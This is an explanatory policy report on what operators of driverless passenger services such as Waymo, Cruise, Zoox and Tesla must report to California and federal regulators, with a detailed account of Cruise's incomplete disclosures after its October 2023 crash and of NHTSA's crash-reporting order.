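# Data-sharing and performance-reporting requirements for operators of autonomous mobility services

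## What are operators of driverless passenger services asked to report, and to whom?

An autonomous mobility service carries passengers in vehicles that drive themselves, such as robotaxis, which riders hail by phone, on-demand shuttles and automated buses. The company running the service holds nearly all of the detailed records of where each vehicle drove, when it carried someone, where it got stuck and what it hit. Public authorities need some of this data to decide who may operate, respond when something goes wrong and plan streets. Data-reporting requirements oblige companies to provide it.

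An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, without a human watching the road. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, grades automation from 0 to 5. At level 3 a person must stay ready to take over, so only levels 4 and 5 allow an empty driver's seat, according to the International Transport Forum's *Making Automated Vehicles Work for Better Transport Services* (2023). The stated conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), are the places, roads, speeds, weather and times in which the system can drive. Anyone reading the data needs to know the ODD, because a fleet that keeps to slow streets in dry weather will produce different data from one that uses freeways in the rain.

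The operator is the company that holds the permission to run the service, whether or not it made the driving system. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US market, makes the driving system and runs the service. Kolumbus, a Norwegian bus and ferry company, runs automated buses that one Turkish firm built and another equipped with a driving system. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, expects it to become more common for different companies to fill these roles, and recommends that governments treat the developer and the service provider as separate legal actors.

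US regulators use different terms for the companies that must report to them. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which permits autonomous vehicles to use the state's roads, places its duties on the "manufacturer". The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which permits companies to carry passengers in those vehicles, regulates the "carrier". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, addresses its crash-reporting order, currently the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, to manufacturers and operators that it lists by name. All these terms apply to Waymo. In a service built like Kolumbus's, however, different firms could well hold the ride records and the driving system's logs, and a regulator that asked only one of them would get only some of the data.

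### Reporting, sharing and the uses of data

The International Transport Forum's *Reporting Mobility Data* (2022) defines data reporting as companies giving data to public authorities so that the authorities can monitor, guide or intervene. It defines data sharing as the exchange of data among companies and other parties that keeps services running, such as a feed of available vehicles or a booking that spans two transport providers. This report also uses "sharing" for the later step in which an authority passes reported data on to other agencies, researchers or the public. Reporting is always compulsory to some degree, either by direct order or as a condition of a permit.

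Authorities use reported data for planning, operations and enforcement, and each use calls for a different level of detail. A planner deciding where to put a bus lane wants to know how many trips run between each pair of districts at each hour, and periodic totals provide this. Personal detail adds little, and the agency cannot publish it, so the public cannot check or contest a plan that relies on it.

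Traffic managers need more precise locations and more recent data than planners do, because they have to respond to problems while they are happening. The International Transport Forum thinks zones and time bands will often be enough for them, with a delay of minutes rather than seconds. Enforcement is the most sensitive use because it requires the particular vehicle and the exact place and time, so that a citation can name an offender. The forum would have authorities keep data only on incidents that break a rule, send that data through a separate, more secure channel, and delete it once the case and any appeals end.

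This scheme leans towards collecting less data, and companies were involved in producing it. The forum's Corporate Partnership Board, whose members included Cruise and Uber, funded the study, and a Waymo representative took part in the workshop behind it. Its reasoning about how much detail to collect is still sound, but it handles safety oversight less well, because that purpose spans more than one of its categories. A regulator checking whether a fleet is improving needs trends, as a planner does, but must also be able to identify a single bad event and follow it up.

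The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) used to collect quarterly counts of incidents such as citations and complaints, but found that the counts did not show patterns by place or time of day. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) instead requires operators to report each incident separately, with its time and coordinates.

### What companies hand over

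Operators are asked to report crashes, driving events without a crash, trips and mileage, and to provide documents. The crashes include collisions after which a vehicle is towed away. The driving events include vehicle immobilizations, the DMV's term for when a driverless vehicle stops in an active lane and stays there until a person retrieves it or drives it off. The CPUC's files have one row for each ride request, including requests the company failed to fulfil. The documents include the safety case that a company seeking a DMV permit must now prepare, which is a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

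Regulators have changed their minds about the second family more than about the others. For years the California DMV's main measure was the disengagement, a switch from automated to manual control because the system failed or safety required it. But companies had to report disengagements only for vehicles in testing, and the DMV confirms that services with deployment permits, which sell rides to the public, were exempt. The DMV has since replaced disengagements with immobilizations, system failures and hard braking, although the braking reports also apply only to testing.

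### One trip across San Francisco

Both state and federal agencies regulate driverless passenger rides. In California, a company needs a DMV permit before the CPUC will consider letting it carry passengers, and NHTSA's order applies regardless of what the state decides. The CPUC divides a paid robotaxi trip into three periods: waiting for a request (Period 1), driving to the pickup (Period 2), and carrying the passenger (Period 3).

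If nothing goes wrong on a trip, the operator reports nothing about it to NHTSA. The CPUC receives a row in a quarterly file with the trip's time and mileage, the vehicle's identification number, and the location by zip code and census tract. The DMV receives the miles as part of a total. None of these rules requires the operator to send the city a record of the trip.

Suppose the car gets stuck beside a streetcar stop, and a remote worker needs three minutes to get it moving. The CPUC counts this as a stoppage event because the car could not proceed without outside assistance and was stopped for at least two minutes. The operator must report where it happened, whether the car blocked anything, such as a transit lane or crosswalk, and whether the passenger reached the destination. The DMV would not receive an immobilization report, because nobody had to retrieve the car or drive it. The two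 agencies' definitions only partly overlap. The DMV's 2026 rules leave the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis unchanged, according to *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington.

If another driver hits a robotaxi and a tow truck has to remove it, the company must report the crash to NHTSA within five days of learning of it. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report. NHTSA uses these reports mainly to look for defects in the driving system. The CPUC requires an unredacted copy at the same time. The DMV now also requires crash data in the federal format, and will continue to do so even if the federal government withdraws its order, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing.

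San Francisco has the weakest claim to the data, even though the car is blocking its streets. Companies must give law enforcement a plan for how first responders should deal with the vehicles, and must tell local authorities where and when they will test. Since January 2026, a police officer who sees a robotaxi break a traffic rule can also write a notice of noncompliance. The officer leaves the notice in the vehicle, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marked the driving as dangerous. The police need not send the DMV a copy, and according to the California State Assembly's paper, they have no clear way to check whether the notice arrived.

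For everything else, the city depends on what others publish. NHTSA posts summaries of reported crashes, and the CPUC posts the operators' files, with some cells redacted, on its *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page. These come too late for anyone managing traffic, because a car that blocks a street in January appears in a report due on 1 May. San Francisco asked for monthly reports, but the CPUC kept the quarterly schedule after the companies objected to the burden.

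Before the newer reporting duties existed, officials had incomplete information about stalled cars. When the San Francisco County Transportation Authority opposed Waymo's expansion in January 2023, its evidence included 911 calls, which it thought captured only a fraction of the stops because many happened late at night, when few people were around. The DMV knew of stalled cars only through social media and the news.

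### Reporting a result and reaching one

California's rules use two minutes both as a reporting threshold and as a performance deadline. The CPUC requires a separate, detailed report for any stoppage that reaches two minutes, but a car that sits for twenty minutes does not breach that rule as long as the operator files the event. The DMV gives a company two minutes to direct its fleet out of an area that emergency officials have declared off limits. The California DMV's press release announcing its rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also lists a requirement to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds.

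When a blackout knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers phoned the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and were kept on hold for 53 minutes on one call. A stop of two minutes or more is reportable if the car needed outside help, while a 53-minute wait on the emergency line has been a violation since July 2026.

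Regulators usually impose reporting duties before other rules because they can write them without knowing what good performance looks like. The CPUC gave roughly this reason for defining stoppages broadly, saying it wanted to learn about their causes and consequences before writing further rules. But a company can comply fully with its reporting duties while its service gets worse, unless someone reads the reports and has the power to act on them.

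### From the first testing rules to 2026

California and NHTSA built up these duties over twelve years.

- 2014: The DMV issued rules for testing with a safety driver aboard.
- April 2018: DMV rules for driverless testing and deployment took effect, with yearly disengagement reports for test vehicles.
- May 2018: The CPUC created a pilot programme for free passenger rides, with quarterly reports of totals.
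- November 2020: The CPUC opened the way to paid rides and required trip-level data from the companies offering them.
- 2021: NHTSA issued its first Standing General Order on crashes, to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*.
- June 2022: The CPUC issued its first permit for paid driverless service, to Cruise, which lost its driverless DMV permits after dragging a pedestrian in October 2023.
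- November 2024: The CPUC adopted reports on individual incidents and stoppage events.
- June 2025: The third amended version of the federal order took effect, as NHTSA records.
- March 2026: NHTSA sought approval to go on collecting the crash reports for three more years.
- April 2026: The DMV finalized its new regulations, which replaced disengagement reports and extended crash reporting to every permit type.
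- September 2026: A CPUC commissioner proposed publishing the ODD of more passenger services, in the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a draft with no legal force until the commission votes for it.

Most of these rules were written when there was little to report. Before December 2022, driverless passenger service in California averaged under 10,000 miles per three-month reporting period. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo alone drove 33.3 million miles in the state, 47.9% of them with no rider aboard. In September, its busiest month there so far, it completed 1,528,823 rides. These figures come from Hubbard's (2026) analysis of the CPUC filings, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

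National figures are rougher because they rest on company announcements and press reports. Waymo's service was open to the public in 14 cities by early September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). According to Stumpf (2026), who relays another outlet's unnamed sources in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027.

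Other operators are still much smaller than Waymo. Zoox, whose purpose-built vehicles lack the equipment a human driver would need, completed 13,386 trips in California in June 2026, according to *Operating activity*, Platform Aeronaut's compilation of CPUC filings. That is about 1% of Waymo's total that month, so for now Waymo accounts for the great majority of California's record of driverless passenger service.

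## What gives a regulator the power to demand data, and what if data are withheld?

A regulator can get data from a company in two main ways. Lawmakers can give an agency the power to demand information directly, or the agency can make reporting a condition of keeping a permit the company needs. NHTSA relies on a direct power, while California's DMV and CPUC rely mostly on permits. If a company withholds data, NHTSA can fine it, and the DMV can take its cars off the road.

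### Demanding data by statute and by permit

NHTSA's power comes from section 30166 of title 49 of the US Code, part of the federal vehicle safety law. By "general or special order", the agency can require any person to file reports or answer specific questions, and it can require that they do so under oath. The Standing General Order takes its name from that phrase. NHTSA does not have to wait for a company to apply, which is useful because the federal government does not license robotaxi services. Companies that fail to report face civil penalties, which in 2025 were about $28,000 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

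In California, the duty to report starts when a manufacturer applies for the DMV's approval, which section 38750 of the Vehicle Code requires before the manufacturer runs autonomous vehicles on public roads. The same section requires the DMV to adopt whatever requirements it finds necessary for safe operation, and this is the legal basis for the reporting rules. The DMV's 2026 rules for commercial service, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, also require companies to sign the plans and reports in their applications under penalty of perjury.

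The CPUC has an older power, which it first used on businesses such as limousine firms. A robotaxi company is legally a "charter-party carrier", meaning someone who carries people by motor vehicle for pay. Section 5381 of the Public Utilities Code lets the commission supervise such carriers and do all things "necessary and convenient" to that end. Section 425 lets its staff inspect a carrier's books, records and correspondence. The CPUC notes in its September 2026 draft decision that this inspection power can extend to companies that control the carrier or are affiliated with it. That could help where one firm sells the rides and a sister company keeps the driving logs, though the power would not obviously reach an unrelated supplier.

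General Order 157-E, the CPUC's detailed rulebook for these carriers, is written for vehicles with human drivers. The required vehicle inspection covers windshield wipers, mirrors and the speedometer, so Zoox had to ask for exemptions for its purpose-built vehicles. Under the draft decision, such requests would be unnecessary for equipment that no other law requires.

### Disputes over the CPUC's remit

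Each agency can ask only for data that serve its purpose. NHTSA enforces vehicle safety law, so it would struggle to justify asking how long wheelchair users wait for a ride. The DMV's statute concerns safe operation. The CPUC has the broadest authority of the three, covering passenger and driver safety, consumer protection and the fitness of the companies, but the industry still challenged its data rules.

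The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association and Zoox argued in 2024 that the CPUC's proposed reports went beyond passenger safety into matters overseen by the DMV and the federal government. The CPUC replied that it has jurisdiction over every company it permits to carry passengers, whether or not a human drives. It accepted that many consequences of a stalled car are matters for the DMV, federal agencies or local police. But a stalled car can strand the passenger inside it or one waiting for pickup, so the commission considered stops relevant to passenger safety even when the car is empty. It therefore rejected Waymo's suggestion to limit the reports to stops with a passenger on board.

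This reasoning works well for a car on its way to a pickup. It is weaker for a car with no ride assigned that blocks a bike lane, and weaker still for congestion and air pollution, which the commission's formal conclusions also list as things the data will help evaluate. For congestion and pollution, the commission probably has to rely on the broad wording of section 5381 and on its observation that other agencies could use the data.

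Waymo and the industry association also warned that reports of routine stops might mislead the public. The commission called this concern premature because it had not yet decided how much to publish.

A second dispute was over who could change the reporting forms. Waymo argued that staff had no authority "to modify Commission-mandated requirements or add entirely new data elements". Waymo and Cruise later said that letting staff change the forms improperly delegated the commission's policymaking power. The CPUC disagreed and authorized staff to add or delete fields without a new decision. It had already given them similar authority over reports from ride-hailing companies, and it did not want to open a new rulemaking for every change to a form.

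Staff still cannot alter a commission order, but the line between refining a form and creating a new requirement is unclear. For example, San Francisco's County Transportation Authority wanted citations linked to individual trips. The commission declined for the time being, but left staff free to add a field linking each stoppage to a trip. That field would let an analyst combine two otherwise separate files and see which trips tend to involve stoppages.

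### Federal limits on reporting

NHTSA's power to demand data also depends on approval from the White House budget office. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs this approval before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. An approval lasts three years at most, and if it lapses, the agency cannot penalize anyone for not answering. In March 2026, NHTSA asked to renew its approval to collect crash reports.

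The DMV's crash-reporting requirement would remain in force if the federal order expired, and the CPUC has authorized its staff to continue or modify its own collision reporting in that event.

Pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, also limits state regulators. A state may not set its own standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard already covers. Covington thinks this could threaten parts of the DMV's 2026 rules, such as the requirements for a two-way voice link and a visual indicator that the driving system is on. Reporting duties look safer because they do not change how manufacturers build vehicles.

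Congress could still change that, and two bills from the 2025–2026 session take different approaches. Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Safety Data Act would give federal reporting a firmer basis in statute and extend it to mileage and unplanned stops. Representative Bob Latta's SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require companies to prepare a safety case and would restrict states' power to regulate the design and performance of driving systems. Neither was law when the DMV finalized its rules in April 2026. The SELF DRIVE Act's effect on state reporting rules would depend largely on how courts read "performance", since a company could argue that a state regulates performance when it demands a report on every stall. Covington also reports that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn or negate the DMV's rules, and that the California Teamsters have vowed to sue.

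### Cities, Texas and Arizona

Cities usually have neither kind of power. In California, state agencies issue the permits, so cities have no permit to which they could attach a reporting condition. A 2024 bill that would have given cities a larger role failed. A 2017 Texas law expressly bars cities from regulating the operation of automated vehicles.

Texas has since passed Senate Bill 2807 (2025), which requires a company to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before it carries passengers or goods commercially with no human driver. The requirement took effect in 2026. Applicants must attest that their vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a stop, if the system cannot continue driving. They must also have insurance and a plan for first responders. The department can suspend, revoke or restrict an authorization if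 the vehicles endanger the public.

The Texas statute does not require routine reports of trips, mileage or stalled cars like those in California. The state has the power to stop a service, but it has arranged to receive little of the information it would need to decide when to do so. It could add reporting conditions later, as California did.

Arizona requires even less. Under a 2021 law, a company must certify in writing that its driverless vehicles meet a similar list of requirements and file a plan for how police should interact with them. It does not have to send the state regular performance data. The state can still act forcefully once a failure becomes public. In 2018, the governor ordered Uber to stop testing after one of its test vehicles killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

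NHTSA's order is the main source of crash data in Arizona and Texas. According to the California State Assembly, companies have reported 435 crashes in Arizona and 237 in Texas since 2021, compared with 1,352 in California. If the federal order lapsed, Arizona and Texas would have to rely on police records and whatever the companies chose to publish.

### Tesla and the chauffeured ride

A company can also stay outside California's autonomous-vehicle reporting by offering rides with a driver who uses only driver assistance, which requires the driver to keep watching the road. The legal definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes this technology. Having a driver aboard does not by itself exempt a company, because the CPUC also has permits for autonomous service with a safety driver, and the companies that hold them file autonomous-vehicle reports.

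Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area did not have to file the quarterly reports on driverless trips, incidents and stoppages, because Tesla held an ordinary charter-party permit from the CPUC and no permit for autonomous passenger service. When the service opened in July 2025, employees sat in the driver's seat and supervised the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software. NHTSA's order still applied, because it also covers some driver-assistance crashes. In Austin, where Tesla moved its safety monitors to the passenger seat, the company reported crashes to NHTSA as automated-driving crashes.

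There is a reasonable case for treating the two kinds of service differently, because a stalled car is weaker evidence about the software when a human is responsible for the driving. But the difference leaves California with little data on a system in the months before its maker removes the driver, when a regulator would most want it.

The California DMV has tried not to depend on how a company labels its own vehicles. Its draft wording from January (California DMV, 2026) would let the department use any relevant information, including demonstrations and reports from other regulators, to decide whether a vehicle counts as autonomous. The department also restricts advertising that would lead a reasonable person to think a vehicle is autonomous, but that rule is about marketing and does not by itself bring a chauffeured service into the CPUC's reporting programme.

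### What Cruise told each agency

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed California's agencies how much they depended on a company's willingness to volunteer information. At about 9:30 p.m., a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk and threw the person into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). Cruise later told NHTSA that the driving system had mistaken the impact for a side collision.

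The most detailed account of what Cruise disclosed is an investigation report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the firm's clients included Cruise's owner, General Motors, and that the report leaves out GM's internal discussions. The messages and filings reproduced in the report are therefore better evidence than its conclusions about motive.

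At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, a Cruise engineer posted a message to colleagues about the car's second movement. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that day. But executives were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact. They decided to play officials a 45-second video from nine cameras and let it "speak for itself", and the staff giving the briefings would discuss the dragging only if someone asked.

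At the NHTSA meeting, the internet connection was poor, and the presenter paused the video at the moment of impact and never restarted it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon but left the dragging out of the written crash report it filed an hour later. In its ten-day update, Cruise again left out the dragging and told NHTSA there was nothing new. A paralegal drafted the first report and filed the second without a lawyer's review.

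The federal order requires a description of events before, during and after the crash, but some employees thought they had to describe only the collision. The dragging finally appeared in the report of 3 November, after GM pressed Cruise to include it.

Cruise and the California DMV still disagree about what the department saw. According to the DMV, the video ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. Cruise employees recalled showing the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel concluded that they had played it or tried to, but an internal forensic review could not establish which video they used.

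Both sides agree that nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another government agency and asked for the full video. At a meeting on 13 October, Cruise first showed a longer compilation that left out the camera angles with the clearest view. The DMV received the full video later that day.

San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, by contrast, saw the video when they met Cruise on the afternoon of 3 October. They asked whether the car had moved with the person underneath, and Cruise said directly that it had. They had the least formal power over Cruise but got the fullest account, because the video played without interruption and they knew what to ask.

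Cruise phoned the CPUC but did not mention the dragging. A Cruise employee remembered offering to show the video, while the commission's analyst stated in a sworn declaration that Cruise made no such offer. The commission then sent written questions, which Cruise answered on 19 October, the due date. Cruise attached the full video, but in its written description it mentioned only that the car had tried to pull out of the lane.

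The DMV had no detailed crash report to check any of this against. Its form for autonomous-vehicle crashes applied to testing, and this car was running under a deployment permit, so Cruise decided it did not have to file one. Cruise instead submitted a general accident form with insurance details and no narrative. The DMV's 2026 rules extended the autonomous-vehicle crash-reporting requirement to deployed vehicles.

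### The sanctions

On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended, but did not revoke, Cruise's permits for commercial deployment and driverless testing. The California State Assembly uses both words in its paper. Under the order, Cruise could resume service once it showed it had corrected the deficiencies, and *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no time limit. CBS News reported that Cruise could also keep testing with a safety driver. In practice the suspension was permanent, because Cruise never regained its driverless permits and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

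The California DMV said it suspended Cruise's deployment permit because the vehicles were not safe for public operation and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In its separate order on driverless testing, the DMV treated Cruise's omission of information as a danger in itself, because it made it harder for the department to judge whether the vehicles were safe. Since the DMV had also found fault with the driving, the case does not show whether the department would shut down a service for withholding information alone.

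NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and Cruise recalled 950 driving systems the next month. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports and to provide more information about its fleet and operations. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

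In December 2023, the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be sanctioned for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000, and the commission approved a settlement of $112,500 in June 2024. The three payments total about $2.1 million, which is small compared with the loss of the business. Other operators would have learned to fear the DMV's power over permits far more than the fines.

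### California's tools since 2026

Until 2026, the DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did either. According to the California State Assembly, the department had acted against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire truck, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, a milder step than suspension but one it had no power to order, and Cruise agreed.

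The California DMV's deployment rules now allow it to reduce the number of vehicles in an area, shrink the operating area, cut the hours of service, exclude certain roads or weather conditions, or require a person in the car. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data describing how it has fixed the problem.

The DMV can impose restrictions immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. An operator could contest such a restriction because the clause granting this power refers to a company's "testing", even though it appears in the rules for commercial deployment.

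The rules also give the DMV two formal ways to request information. It can send a Preliminary Information Notice after a traffic violation, a system failure or a credible report from the public, including one posted online. A Request for Information calls for a full description of an incident and all the factors that contributed to it. Either can cover video, the software version and every other incident of the same type. Companies normally have a "reasonable time" to answer, but the DMV can set a shorter deadline for a preliminary notice if it suspects an imminent hazard.

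If a company does not answer, or gives incorrect or misleading information, the DMV can suspend its permit after 30 days' notice. If the company has misrepresented the safety of its driving system, the DMV can suspend the permit immediately, as it did with Cruise. The company can ask for a hearing within five days of an immediate suspension, and the DMV must hold one within 21 days of the request. The suspension stays in force in the meantime.

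Police notices of noncompliance give regulators a source of information that the company does not control. Under the California DMV's rules, these notices begin on 1 July 2026, six months later than the date in the Assembly's paper. After a traffic stop, the DMV still depends on the company to forward the notice. But if an officer writes one without stopping the car, the officer must send copies to both the company and the DMV within 72 hours. The DMV can then ask for sensor data and video of the stop. The notice carries no set penalty, so it mainly serves to prompt further questions.

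### Will companies report more honestly?

One advantage of graduated sanctions over all-or-nothing suspension is that the DMV is more likely to use them. A company has little reason to worry about a penalty so severe that the regulator avoids imposing it.

But milder sanctions can also give a company more reason to hide bad news. A company that cared only about money would conceal a problem whenever the chance of discovery, multiplied by the cost of the penalty for concealment, was less than the cost of the restriction an honest report would bring. If the restriction would cost $10 million and the penalty were a suspension costing $100 million, the company would conceal the problem if it put the chance of discovery below 10%.

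Under the old rules, a company that honestly reported a moderate problem would often have faced no penalty, because the DMV had no moderate response. Now the company may lose the use of half its fleet. The new tools will therefore encourage honesty only if the DMV punishes concealment much more heavily than the problem concealed, or becomes much better at detecting concealment. The rules permit heavier punishment for concealment but do not require it. Better detection depends partly on police notices, public complaints and the agency's own ability to check what companies send.

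Cruise may not have made this calculation. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees had set out to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. One senior employee maintained that the team had gone beyond its regulatory requirements and that NHTSA could have asked questions. If that was the attitude, a written question may do more good than a larger penalty, since Cruise answered San Francisco's officials truthfully when they asked about the second movement.

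The information notices should help, because silence is no longer an acceptable response from a company. They would have helped the DMV less on 3 October 2023, when it did not yet know there was anything to ask about. The new crash rules only partly solve this problem. They require vehicles to store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision and companies to keep it for three years, but the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian after the collision. The DMV can also ask for later footage, if it knows to ask and the company has kept it.

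## What must an operator report after a crash?

The main crash-reporting duty for driverless services in the United States comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO), and California's own crash reporting builds on it. The agency's older early-warning rules were too slow and too narrow to reveal defects in driving systems, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Under those rules, manufacturers reported quarterly, had to include a crash only if someone had made a claim or alleged a defect, and did not have to say whether the vehicle could drive itself. Companies that only operated vehicles did not have to report at all.

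### Who has to report

The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in an attached list and serves with a copy. In May 2026 the list had 106 companies, including carmakers such as Ford, the chip designer Nvidia and shuttle companies such as May Mobility. A new operator has no duty to report until NHTSA adds it. The order does not cover private owners, independent car dealers or government bodies, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. If a public transit agency ran its own automated buses, NHTSA would therefore have to get crash reports from the company that made the buses or their driving system.

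When several named companies are responsible for the same vehicle, one report is enough unless another company has materially different information. Each company must still make sure that somebody has reported.

### Which crashes count

Under the order, a crash is any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. An automated vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything. For example, when a robotaxi brakes abruptly and two cars behind it collide, the robotaxi is involved if someone alleges that its braking contributed.

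The driving system must also have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the moment it ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on counts too. The 30-second window matters when a safety driver takes the wheel, or a driver-assistance system hands back control, just before impact. Without it, a company could attribute the crash to the human driver and not report it. The window makes little difference for a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, because the system is always driving.

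For a vehicle with an ADS, the company must report within five days if anyone died or went to hospital for treatment, if a vehicle struck a "vulnerable road user", if an airbag opened, or if a vehicle needed towing. Vulnerable road users include pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people in wheelchairs. A crash qualifies even if the only injured person was outside the company's vehicle or the only vehicle towed was someone else's.

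Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report if the company expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, the company must report a crash only if the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. This excludes minor collisions in which someone else hits the automated vehicle, but it also excludes some minor injuries. For example, if a driver bumps a stopped robotaxi, causing $800 of damage and giving the passenger a sore neck that a family doctor treats, the order as worded doesn't require anyone to report the crash.

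Crashes involving driver assistance have the same five-day triggers, except towing, and require no monthly reports. These rules cover services like Tesla's chauffeured rides in the Bay Area. If one of those cars hit a wall and needed a tow truck, but no airbag opened and nobody went to hospital, Tesla would not have to tell NHTSA. Waymo would have to report the same crash within five days.

### From first notice to publication

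The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it has not verified the information or disagrees with it. The five days include weekends and holidays. Monthly reports are due on the 15th of the following month.

If a company learns materially new information about a crash it had to report within five days, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month. This requirement applies to nine fields on the form, including the most serious injury alleged and the narrative. The company does not have to search for new information.

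Besides the narrative, the company enters the vehicle's identification number, the version of the driving system, and whether the system was engaged and within its ODD. Other fields cover the road surface, what the vehicle hit, how it was moving before the crash and where it was damaged. The company must also state how it learned of the crash, which under NHTSA's definition of the field could be through the car's data link or a customer's complaint. NHTSA added fields to the form in 2023, including separate hardware and software versions, according to its *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions*, and shortened the form in 2025.

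NHTSA posts the reports as spreadsheets every month. It withholds personal information and anything the company claims is confidential, which can include the narrative. It also adds two identifiers, one linking reports about the same crash and the other linking crashes that involved the same vehicle.

### How the order has changed since 2021

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, moved filing to an online portal without substantially changing the duties, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). At that stage, companies had one day to report a serious crash and had to update the report at ten days, according to Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) gave companies more time to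 report some of these crashes, and the Third Amended Order reduced the duties further.

| | 2021 order | 2023 amendment | Third Amended Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | June 2021 | 15 May 2023 | 16 June 2025 |
| Companies named | 108 | About 114 | 106 in May 2026 |
| Death or hospital treatment (ADS and driver assistance) | One day, update at ten days | One day, update at ten days | Five days |
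| Vulnerable road user (ADS and driver assistance) | One day if involved | One day if involved | Five days if struck |
| Airbag opened, nothing more serious (ADS and driver assistance) | One day | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed, nothing more serious: ADS | One day | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed, nothing more serious: driver assistance | One day | Five days | No report |
| Other ADS crashes | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000, or the ADS vehicle was alone or struck something |
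| Other driver-assistance crashes | No report | No report | No report |
| Month with no crashes | Report saying so | Report saying so | No report |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | Each reports | One report, unless information differs |

NHTSA justifies dropping the one-day deadline by saying that companies had to keep staff on call at weekends, while its own follow-up often did not start for several days. It also says that most companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. For example, on 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 Waymo driving systems and reports that the company informed it on the day of the crash and filed the required report on 28 January, the last day allowed. The order does not require that early contact, so NHTSA now depends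 on companies to volunteer it.

The new damage threshold also makes it hard to compare crash counts from before and after June 2025. Waymo (2025) had to adjust the safety figures on its website to account for the change.

### The 2026 renewal

The Third Amended Order was issued on 24 April 2025 for three years, so it will expire in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends it. NHTSA also needs the White House budget office's approval to collect the reports. That approval dated from 6 March 2023 and ran for three years, so NHTSA had to renew it in 2026. NHTSA opened docket NHTSA-2026-0529 on 4 March 2026, too late to finish the renewal before the three years were up.

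In March, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) requested an extension of a current approval. In May, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) instead requested the "reinstatement" of a previous one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed in between. If so, a company that missed a report during the gap would have a defence against a penalty.

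The "modifications" in NHTSA's notices had already been in force since June 2025, and the agency proposed no new changes to the order. It received 14 comments, four of them from the same person. Most supported renewal but asked for changes.

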